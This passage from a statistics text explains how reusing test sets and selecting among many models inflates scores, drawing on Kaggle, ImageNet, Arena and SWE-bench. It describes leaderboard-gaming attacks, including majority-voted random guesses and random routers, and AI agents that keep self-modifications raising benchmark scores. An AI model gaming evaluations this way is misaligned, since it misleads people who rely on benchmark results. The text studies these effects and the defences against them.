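Nested cross-validation solves this by repeating the whole search for each held-out part. The researcher holds out one of the five parts and chooses a setting by cross-validation within the other four. She trains a model with that setting on all four parts and scores it on the held-out part. She repeats this for each of the other parts and averages the five scores. Each score comes from examples that played no role in training or choosing the model. With 50 settings, this takes 1,255 training runs instead of 250 if each inner cross-validation also uses five parts.

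The five searches may pick five different settings, so the average score estimates how well the search procedure works, not the value of any one model. It also usually slightly underestimates the value of the final model, which the researcher trains on all the data. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that cross-validation doesn't help the organiser of a public competition. Entrants submit only their predicted labels, so the organiser can't retrain their models on different data.

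### What the validation and test sets still share

A random split makes the sampling errors of the validation and test scores independent, but the two scores still share other errors. The same people labelled both sets, using the same definition of a cat, and the photographs came from the same source. If the labellers mistook foxes for cats, a model that learned their mistake would score well on both sets. If the photographs all came from one website, neither score would measure how well the model does on pictures from a security camera.

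The test score is an unbiased estimate of V if V means accuracy on this task, with these labels and data from this source. If V means the program's usefulness to its owners, the difference between usefulness and accuracy is a shared error, which a bigger test set wouldn't reduce.

### Which kind of Goodhart overfitting is

A model overfits when it does better on the data used to train or select it than on new data. Garrabrant says that a test set corrects for regressional Goodhart, but he classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart. Both claims can be right, because the two effects typically arise at different stages.

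Choosing among 50 finished versions on a validation set mainly causes regressional Goodhart. Training can cause extremal Goodhart, by pushing the training score so high that its usual relation to true accuracy breaks down. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives an example from MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset based on handwritten digits. Eight networks averaged between 54% and 65% on examples they had not seen, but all eight scored 100% on the test examples when trained directly on them. The score then no longer distinguishes a good network from a bad one. Raising it that far can also make a network worse, for instance by letting it memorise mislabelled examples.

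A fresh test set gives the right answer on average in both cases, but it corrects only the estimate, not the model. If training has ruined the model, the researcher will learn this from the test score, but to get a better model she must train less aggressively. She could stop earlier, for example, or penalise complicated models (regularization), which Garrabrant recommends as a defence against extremal Goodhart.

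### Scoring many models on one test set

Suppose a researcher fixes k models in advance, scores them all on the same n test examples and reports the highest accuracy. On average, this score exceeds the winner's true accuracy by at most √(ln k / 2n).

To see why, let X(i) be the error in model i's test score. It is an average of n independent terms, each of which varies over a range of width one. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives E[exp(λX(i))] ≤ exp(λ²/8n) for any positive λ. The exponential of the largest error is no bigger than the sum of the exponentials of all k errors, so

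exp(λ · E[max X(i)]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max X(i))] ≤ k · exp(λ²/8n).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves

E[max X(i)] ≤ ln k/λ + λ/8n.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(8n ln k), where it equals √(ln k / 2n). The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so it has the same upper bound.

With 10,000 examples, the limit is 1.1 percentage points for ten models, 1.9 for 1,000 and only 2.6 for a million. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) describes this situation as little cause for concern, because machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples. Some have far fewer. The abstract-puzzle competition ARC Prize acknowledged that by 2024 it had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). For those numbers, the limit is 21 points, even if nobody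 had used one score to improve the next entry.

The limit holds no matter how the errors are correlated, and the actual excess is usually lower. If 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the top score on 10,000 examples is about one point too high. The excess falls to about half a point if the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.75.

### Using one score to choose the next model

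The calculation fails if the choice of models is adaptive, meaning that the researcher looks at some test scores before deciding which models to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists ordinary practices that make the choice adaptive, such as tuning hyperparameters, selecting variables and checking when to stop training.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that greatly inflates a test score without any learning. Suppose a competition has 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. About half the lists score above 50%, the best of them around 51.6%. The entrant keeps the lists that scored above 50% and, for each example, submits the answer that most of them gave. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight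 agreements. The final entry scores about 57% on the hidden labels, although it would be right only half the time on new examples. Its score is therefore seven points too high, nearly four times the limit for models fixed in advance. With k submissions and n labels, the excess from this attack grows like √(k/n), while the limit for models fixed in advance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k.

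The earlier limit extends to adaptive choices if we count every model the researcher might have submitted after every possible history of scores. An accuracy on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values. After 999 such scores, there are so many possible histories that the limit for the thousandth submission is about 68 points, which is too large to be useful. One remedy is to give the researcher less information from each test, which reduces the number of histories and lowers the limit.

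### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a method that lets a researcher consult the same held-out data many times. She can use the training set freely, but only a program has access to the held-out set, and she submits each model to that program.

1. It calculates the model's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, it returns the training score. It adds random noise to the threshold so that she can't find out exactly where it lies.
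3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score plus some random noise. It also subtracts one from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A researcher whose models do equally well on the training and held-out sets learns only that the scores are close. She receives a number from the held-out set only when a model has overfitted. Because of the noise, changing any single held-out example would barely change the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. She therefore can't fit a model to the quirks of particular examples, as the entrant with random guesses did.

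The number of questions that the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the models overfit. However, if a researcher wants 1,000 answers, all within five percentage points of the truth with 95% probability, and sets a budget of ten overfitted models, the theorem as stated requires nearly 70 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues remark that tighter constants are possible. The theorem allows for a researcher who is trying to overfit, so it is too pessimistic for most real researchers.

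Their other method, SparseValidate, gives short answers, such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a certain level. It works without noise because a small number of such answers can reveal only a little about the held-out data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a rule for publishing scores in a competition, where entrants mainly want to know whether they have beaten the best result so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows.

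1. The organiser calculates the submission's score on the hidden labels but doesn't publish it yet.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest whole step. It becomes the new best score.
3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best score again.

The organiser can run a separate Ladder for each team. An entrant who submits random guesses rarely passes the next step, so most submissions give no new information. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a step of five points allows at most about 20 improvements. A list of those improvements and when they happened records everything an entrant has learned, so there are far fewer possible histories than if the organiser published every score.

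The guarantee covers only the best true accuracy among the submissions so far. With 10,000 labels and a well-chosen step, Blum and Hardt's theorem puts the published score within about 16 percentage points of that best accuracy after 1,000 submissions, and within about 19 after a million. These worst-case figures are loose, but they hardly rise with the number of submissions.

A good step size is hard to guess in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size itself. A new submission must beat the best one so far by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between their losses on each example. They tested this version in a simulation with 4,000 labels behind the public score and 8,000 in reserve. When the organiser published every score to five decimal places, the attack made the public score far too good, while performance on the reserve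 labels stayed at chance. With the Ladder, the bias was small, even after they adapted the attack to it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) proposes LadderBoot, a variation that publishes an estimate from a random resample of the test data instead of the rounded score.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, uses something close to the two-measure model by splitting its hidden test data in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and their scores on the private part only at the end. If they overfit to the public part, their public scores will be better than their private ones. The private score serves as the second measure until Kaggle uses it for the final ranking. Selecting the winner by private score makes that score slightly too high as well.

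Blum and Hardt examined a competition to predict the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 examples for the public score and 8,400 for the private one. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, the reverse of what overfitting would produce. Blum and Hardt repeatedly split the private data in half and found that the difference was within the range of chance. They also ran the Ladder on the submissions, and the ranking barely changed.

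Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2019. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, describe it as a meta-analysis of over one hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards. The public ranking also predicted the private one remarkably well, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). But *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies competitions with large differences between public and private scores, and warns that entrants can easily overfit to the public leaderboard.

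A lower private rank can come from noise alone, without repeated tuning. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports a similar check on a benchmark for search engines. The entry that ranked first on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private queries, depending on the metric. Ranks based on so few queries are noisy, and noise can only move an entry down from first place.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

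ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Most researchers used its validation set both to develop their models and to report results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reported scores were too high. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting images of a similar period from the photo website Flickr and paying online workers to check the labels. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new images. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with 2,000 new images.

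Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Sampling error could explain only about one point on ImageNet. The two possible explanations for the rest were that years of reuse had inflated the old scores or that the new images were harder.

To distinguish them, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If reuse had inflated the scores, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had more old scores to learn from, but they lost less. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, but acknowledged that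 their comparison could not detect overfitting that raised every model's old score by the same amount.

How hard the new images were depended heavily on how the researchers selected them. They showed each candidate image to at least ten workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it belonged in its category. Their main test set matched the selection frequencies of the original images, category by category. When they instead took the ten images with the highest frequencies in each category, the models scored two points higher than on the original set.

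#### How noisy matching made the new images harder

The matching turned out to be a case of regression to the mean. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the first pile, keeps only the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. The two groups now have identical results, but if the person flips them again, the fair coins land heads only half the time.

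With only ten workers per image, selection frequencies are noisy too. The pool of Flickr images contained many poor matches for their categories, so a high measured frequency for a Flickr image was often due to luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, so the same measured frequency was less likely to be due to luck. Recht and colleagues chose Flickr images by measured frequency, and the true frequencies of the chosen images were lower than the measured ones.

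Engstrom and colleagues checked this by measuring selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. Recht and colleagues had measured averages of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, and the new measurements gave 85.2% and 80.7%. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers, but the new images now had a lower average than the originals. Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in the original study's data. They repeated the matching using five workers' answers per image and held out the other workers' answers. Compared with the held-out answers, the five used for matching overstated the chosen images' average selection frequency by two to three percentage points.

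They then estimated how the models would have done on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Adjusting with the 40-worker measurements reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements are still somewhat noisy, and statistically modeling the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Overfitting could account for some of that remaining drop, as could other differences between the two sets of images. After the correction, each point gained on the old images went with about 1.01 points on the new ones, so newer models no longer had an advantage, but progress on the old images still seemed to carry over.

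### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they pay attention only to results that clearly beat the previous best, they ignore most of the information in the test scores.

Models trained for the same benchmark also often make very similar predictions, according to Fregonara and colleagues' summary of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania and colleagues, 2019). The models' test errors are then highly correlated, which reduces the winner's curse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that reuse can do less damage when a model must choose among many categories, as on ImageNet, than when the answer is yes or no.

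*Rip van Winkle's Razor* gives a way to estimate the possible damage for a particular model. The estimate depends on how much information it takes to describe the model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If the description is short, the researcher could have ended up with one of only a few models, so the limit for models fixed in advance applies with a modest k. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* applies the same idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research.

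### Tuning directly on the test set

The replication studies could only infer overfitting from differences between datasets. Fregonara and colleagues measured it directly by comparing hyperparameters chosen on a validation set with hyperparameters chosen on the test set. They say choosing them on the test set is common. For example, the official sample code for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, checks accuracy on ImageNet's validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the most accurate version of the model.

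They used two image datasets and three language datasets, with eight types of model on each. They did 30 runs for each type of model on each dataset. In each run they split the data afresh and trained 30 versions of the model with random hyperparameters, for a total of 36,000 models. They recorded the test scores of the version that did best on the validation set and the version that did best on the test set. If the validation and test sets are the same size, these two versions are equally good on average, so the gap between their test scores measures the winner's curse.

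| Dataset | Average gap, by type of model (percentage points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (artificial digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |

The gap was usually smaller than the variation between runs. In most of the runs with no gap, the same version had won on both sets, so choosing on the test set gained nothing. Fregonara and colleagues also tried the CIFAR-10 winners on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues collected. The two kinds of winner did equally well on those images, apart from noise, as one would expect if the gap was luck. A study of automated hyperparameter search, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), likewise found consistently somewhat better results on validation data than on test data, without much overfitting.

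When every model was tuned on the test set instead of validation data, the ranking of the eight types of model stayed the same on three datasets. On each of the other two, two adjacent types with nearly equal scores swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their results support this only when all the competing models are tuned on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the VGG network ranked below a 44-layer ResNet when both were tuned the same way. But VGG tuned on the test set scored 93.71%, higher than the 93.61% scored by the ResNet tuned on validation data.

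The experiment also leaves out the adaptive choices that make reuse dangerous in theory, because the researchers drew all the hyperparameters at random and no version depended on an earlier score. They note that searches that learn from earlier results could overfit more, and that their experiment doesn't capture many groups reusing a test set over the years.

### When a leaderboard reports several scores

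Most of the reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score. Allouah and Duchi study leaderboards that report several scores, such as accuracy on different tasks, and let users choose how to weight them. The Ladder works because few submissions can set a new record. With several scores, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each may reveal something new about the test set.

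For a fixed number of scores, the test set needed to track the best results still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But once the number of scores exceeds a certain multiple of log k, the size needed in the worst case grows with √k, so using ten scores may be much riskier than using one.

Allouah and Duchi tested this on four collections of language-model results, using a version of Blum and Hardt's attack. They submitted random routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing language models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's task-by-task scores unless an earlier router had matched or beaten it on every task. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between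 leaderboard and held-out scores. A false winner is an entry that came first on the leaderboard but not on the held-out data.

| Benchmark | Score gap, overall score only (points) | Score gap, task scores (points) | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
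| Open LLM | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem. But their results weaken one explanation for the good record of older benchmarks, because considering only clear improvements offers less protection when there are many ways to improve.

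An AI agent that repeatedly modifies itself and keeps whatever raises its benchmark score could make many submissions, and it adapts to the test set at every step. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method called REUSE, in which the agent learns only whether it may keep each change. The method counts all possible sequences of acceptances and rejections and divides the permitted risk of error among them. Each acceptance therefore requires stronger evidence than it would on a fresh test set.

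## Language-model leaderboards: many private entries and one published score

A company that builds a language model often has several finished versions and has to choose one to release. If it scores them all on a public leaderboard and publishes only the highest score, readers can't tell how many versions it tested. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked language models by visitors' votes since 2023 and is now called Arena.

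### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor types a question and receives answers from two models, which the website chooses and labels only A and B. The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes.

A model's share of wins would be a poor measure of its quality, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank athletes. It gives each language model i a strength β(i) and assumes that i beats j with probability

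1 / (1 + exp(β(j) − β(i))).

Arena calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts each strength β to a rating with the formula 1000 + (400/ln 10) · β. A 400-point lead then means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%.

Let a model's true value V be the rating it would have after an unlimited number of votes from the same public. Its rating so far is the first measure, and the error comes from the limited number of votes. Against equally strong opponents, the share of n votes that a model wins has a standard error of 1/(2√n). Near even odds, each unit of β changes the chance of winning by 1/4. Dividing 1/(2√n) by 1/4 gives a standard error of 2/√n for β, or about 347/√n rating points. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reach the same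 formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Singh and colleagues ran a program between January and March 2025 to count the unreleased models that developers were testing on Arena. It collected 5,864 pairs of answers and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten and Amazon had seven. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that process images, for a total of 43.

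Arena did not require developers to publish the ratings of these variants, so a developer could release the one with the highest rating and not mention the rest. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private ratings, so their count doesn't show how much Meta gained. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

### The best of several equal variants

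Suppose a developer submits N variants with the same true rating. Their measured ratings differ only by chance, and the highest exceeds the true rating on average by the amounts in the table, which assumes independent normal errors.

| Number of equal variants | Excess with 1,000 votes each (points) | Excess with 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
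| 50 | 25 | 14 |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues give an upper limit of 17.7 points on the average excess, using the standard error times √(2 ln N). Arena puts the effect at about 11 points in the same case. These effects are small in terms of votes, since a 14-point lead means winning 52% of them, but they can still change a model's rank where many models have similar ratings.

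Fresh votes on the chosen variant correct the excess in its rating. If the developer picks the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants after 3,000 votes each, that variant's rating is on average 12.7 points too high. A rating calculated only from another 3,000 votes on it is right on average, with a standard error of 6.3 points.

If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones instead, the excess shrinks but does not disappear, because the combined rating is roughly an average of the old and new ratings, weighted by votes. After 3,000 new votes, about half of the excess remains, and after 27,000, about a tenth. Arena's reply that the bias "quickly goes to zero" is therefore right in the long run, but the speed depends on how many votes the variant received before its release.

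### When the variants really differ

Singh and colleagues also simulated variants of unequal quality, with an average rating of 1,200. With 20 variants, the top rating was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. A summary in the same paper gives a rise of about 100 points with only ten variants, which doesn't fit that result. Arena objected that the rise depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily.

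The more serious problem is that most of such a rise reflects real differences between the variants. If 50 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, the highest measured rating is on average 47 points above the variants' average. The true ratings have a variance of 400 and the errors have a variance of about 40, so by the shrinkage formula ten-elevenths of the rise is real. On average, the chosen variant is about 43 points better than the average one, and its rating is about 4 points too high. Singh and colleagues call the whole rise "bias" and put it at about 56 points with their approximate formula, but only the 4 points are bias for a reader who wants to know how good the released model is.

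The rest matters for fairness between developers. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues let a weaker family of models enter many variants and a stronger family enter only one. The weaker family could rank higher by publishing its highest-scoring variant. That variant may truly be better than the stronger family's single entry, but the leaderboard would be a poor guide to which developer generally builds better models.

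Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about who could test variants privately. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and found no private variants from academic laboratories. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its system had room for. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear about this.

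### Two identical models with different ratings

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them.

Arena correctly objected that the difference between the two ratings is ordinary noise, since their uncertainty intervals overlap. But noise alone is enough for a developer to gain by picking the higher rating. The intervals extended about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the higher of two such ratings is about six points too high on average.

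The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Under the same assumption about the intervals, the 38-point difference is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real, and fresh votes on both versions would show how much.

### What fresh votes cannot correct

A second round of votes helps only if the voters judge the model that the public can use. Meta's first Llama 4 entry was a different, customised model, so more votes would have made its rating more precise without measuring the public version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the publicly downloadable version separately and announced a change to its policies.

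Fresh votes also come from the same public, with the same tastes. If visitors prefer confident or flattering answers, a variant that gives them will do well in both rounds. This is not an error if V is popularity with Arena's visitors, but if V is usefulness to a company's customers, both rounds share an error that no number of votes will reveal.

Singh and colleagues looked for a gap of this kind by training three versions of one model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, with a language model as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data therefore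 improved results on Arena's kind of question without improving MMLU scores. Arena rightly points out that a fixed test with an automatic judge is not the same as its live vote, so the experiment doesn't measure how many rating points a developer could gain.

### How Arena changed its rules

In its reply, which cites leaderboard statistics of 27 April 2025, Arena promised to mark a released model's rating as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the mark appeared on 18 September 2025 as "preliminary". It applies to any model that a developer first tested anonymously, however many variants there were.

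The policy of 30 April 2026 keeps this rule but requires only "enough" fresh votes and gives no number. Arena still lets developers test several variants and shares the results with them privately. It does not promise to drop the earlier votes once it removes the mark, so part of the excess may remain.

On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated the ratings of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on four of its leaderboards, counting only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason, and the change may have had nothing to do with private testing. Arena could use the same method, counting votes from the release date onwards, to get an unbiased second measure of any variant that a developer picked on its private rating.

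Singh and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which Arena would publish every variant's rating and limit each developer to testing perhaps three at a time. Readers could then see how many variants the winner had beaten and correct its rating. Fresh votes make that correction unnecessary, but they don't give smaller developers the same chance as larger ones to find their best variant.

### Test questions in the training data

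Arena's visitors keep asking new questions, although some questions recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Most other tests of language models use a fixed list of questions. If the list is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text that developers use to train their models.

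Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems of a certain kind, and a test contains 500 of them. The model's training data included the solutions to 50 of the 500, and it can reproduce them all. It then scores 100% on those 50 and about 60% on the other 450, for a total of about 64%. Averaging many runs of the test removes the chance variation between them but not the four extra points, because the model can reproduce the same 50 solutions every time. Detecting the excess requires testing the model on problems whose solutions were not in its training data.

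Unlike the winner's curse, this error can occur without selection. A developer that trains a single model and tests it once can still publish a score that is too high. Selection increases the error if the variants have seen different amounts of the test, because the highest-scoring variant then tends to be one that has seen more.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the program's code, and must write a fix. The model succeeds if the fixed program passes automated tests that the model can't see. The problems come from public websites, where the original programmers' fixes are also available.

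OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leakage and faulty tests as separate reasons.

To look for leakage, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it could only have learned in training. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three of the models questioned reproduced the original correction or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, repeated a programmer's comment word for word.

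These results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but gives no estimate of the increase in percentage points.

To check for faulty tests, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

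| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | They reject correct solutions that differ in some detail, such as the name of a function |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | They check for features that the description does not mention |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Various |

Faulty tests lower scores and leakage raises them. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, and every other problem was sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement was probably not real. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed.

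The two faults also interact, because remembering the original correction makes it easy to pass a test that demands a particular function name, which would otherwise be nearly impossible to guess. In one such case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and a rough guess at which version of the software had introduced it. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

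OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder cases of leakage, and no model reproduced a complete correction word for word. But OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, which is a separate problem from leakage.

### Holding questions back

The direct remedy for leakage is to keep some questions secret. ARC Prize, which runs the abstract-puzzle competition, publishes some of its puzzles and keeps others in a semi-private set and a private set.

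ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to score commercial models. These run on their developers' computers, so each test sends the company the puzzles, though not the answers. The company could in principle store the puzzles and have people solve them. ARC Prize reserves the private set for its contest on Kaggle. Entrants submit their programs, which run without an internet connection, so the puzzles don't leave the contest's computers. This protects the puzzles better, but few companies would hand over their best model.

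A secret test can still be overused. ARC Prize has reported thousands of scores on its private tasks, and each score revealed a little about them, even though entrants never saw the puzzles. If a developer ran 27 variants on a secret test and published the best score, that score would also tend to be too high, because of the winner's curse again.

For tests that must be public, OpenAI recommends two weaker protections. One is to password-protect the files, and the other is to include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Both depend on the people who collect the data being careful. OpenAI also favours tests that experts write in private, such as its own GDPval, a set of professional tasks graded by humans. These tests cost more, and a developer that owns one must keep it from the staff who train its models.

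Holding questions back also makes mistakes in them harder to find. The engineers who examined SWE-bench Verified could read every problem and every test. Outsiders who can't read the questions depend on the owner to find the faulty ones.

If a model scores lower on a benchmark's secret questions than on its public ones, the public questions may have leaked into its training data, or the secret questions may be harder. Recht and colleagues faced this problem when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. Testing an older model, whose training ended before the public questions appeared, can partly separate the two explanations. Suppose the older model scores 40% on the public questions and 35% on the secret ones, while a newer model scores 80% and 65%. The older model can't have seen either set, so its five-point drop reflects difficulty. If the added difficulty also lowers the newer model's score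 by five points, leakage accounts for the other ten. But harder questions may lower the scores of strong and weak models by different amounts, so a comparison with several older models of different strengths would be safer.

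## Online experiments: estimating the gain from features chosen as winners

Companies that run websites and apps try out new features in A/B tests. They show the current version to one random group of users and the new version to another, then compare the groups on a metric such as orders per visitor. Because the groups are random, the difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the feature's effect. Here the candidates are features, the true value V is a feature's real effect on the metric, and the estimate from the test is the first measure.

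Companies usually launch only the features that did well in experiments. Many then add up the estimated gains of the launched features to see how much a team has achieved. The total is too high, because choosing features with high estimates also selects for high error. A company could test each winner again on newly arriving users, but that would leave fewer users for testing new features. Much of the research therefore looks for corrections that reuse the original data.

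### How much the total overstates

Suppose a feature's estimated effect is U = V + X, where the error X is normal with standard deviation σ (the standard error), and the company launches the feature if U is above a bar c. A launched feature adds its error to the reported total, and a rejected one adds nothing. The average overstatement per feature tested is therefore

E[X · 1{U > c}] = σ · φ((c − V)/σ),

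where φ is the standard normal density. The right-hand side is the integral of x times the error's density over all errors large enough to clear the bar, that is, above c − V. The overstatement of the whole total is the sum of this quantity over every feature tested.

The table applies the formula to a bar of 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. All effects are in standard errors.

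| True effect | Chance of launch | Average reported gain if launched | Overstatement if launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 52% | 2.77 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 85% | 3.27 | 0.27 |

A team that tests 100 useless features will launch two or three of them and report a total gain of about 5.8 standard errors. Companies often divide resources among product groups according to such totals. Kessler (2024) shows in *Overcoming the winner's curse* that these totals can significantly overstate a group's impact and distort the allocation.

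The formula can't correct the total directly, because it contains the unknown V. The simplest solution is to replace V with each feature's estimated effect. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction for the total effect of launched features at Airbnb. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes their correction as using such plug-in estimates and the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies.

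Substituting the observed effects for the true ones gives only a rough correction. For 100 useless features, it would subtract 10.8 standard errors on average, when the real excess is 5.8. For 100 features with true effects of two standard errors, it would subtract 28, when the real excess is 40. It also corrects only the total, so the company can't use it to identify which launched features were lucky.

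### Keeping some users off the new features

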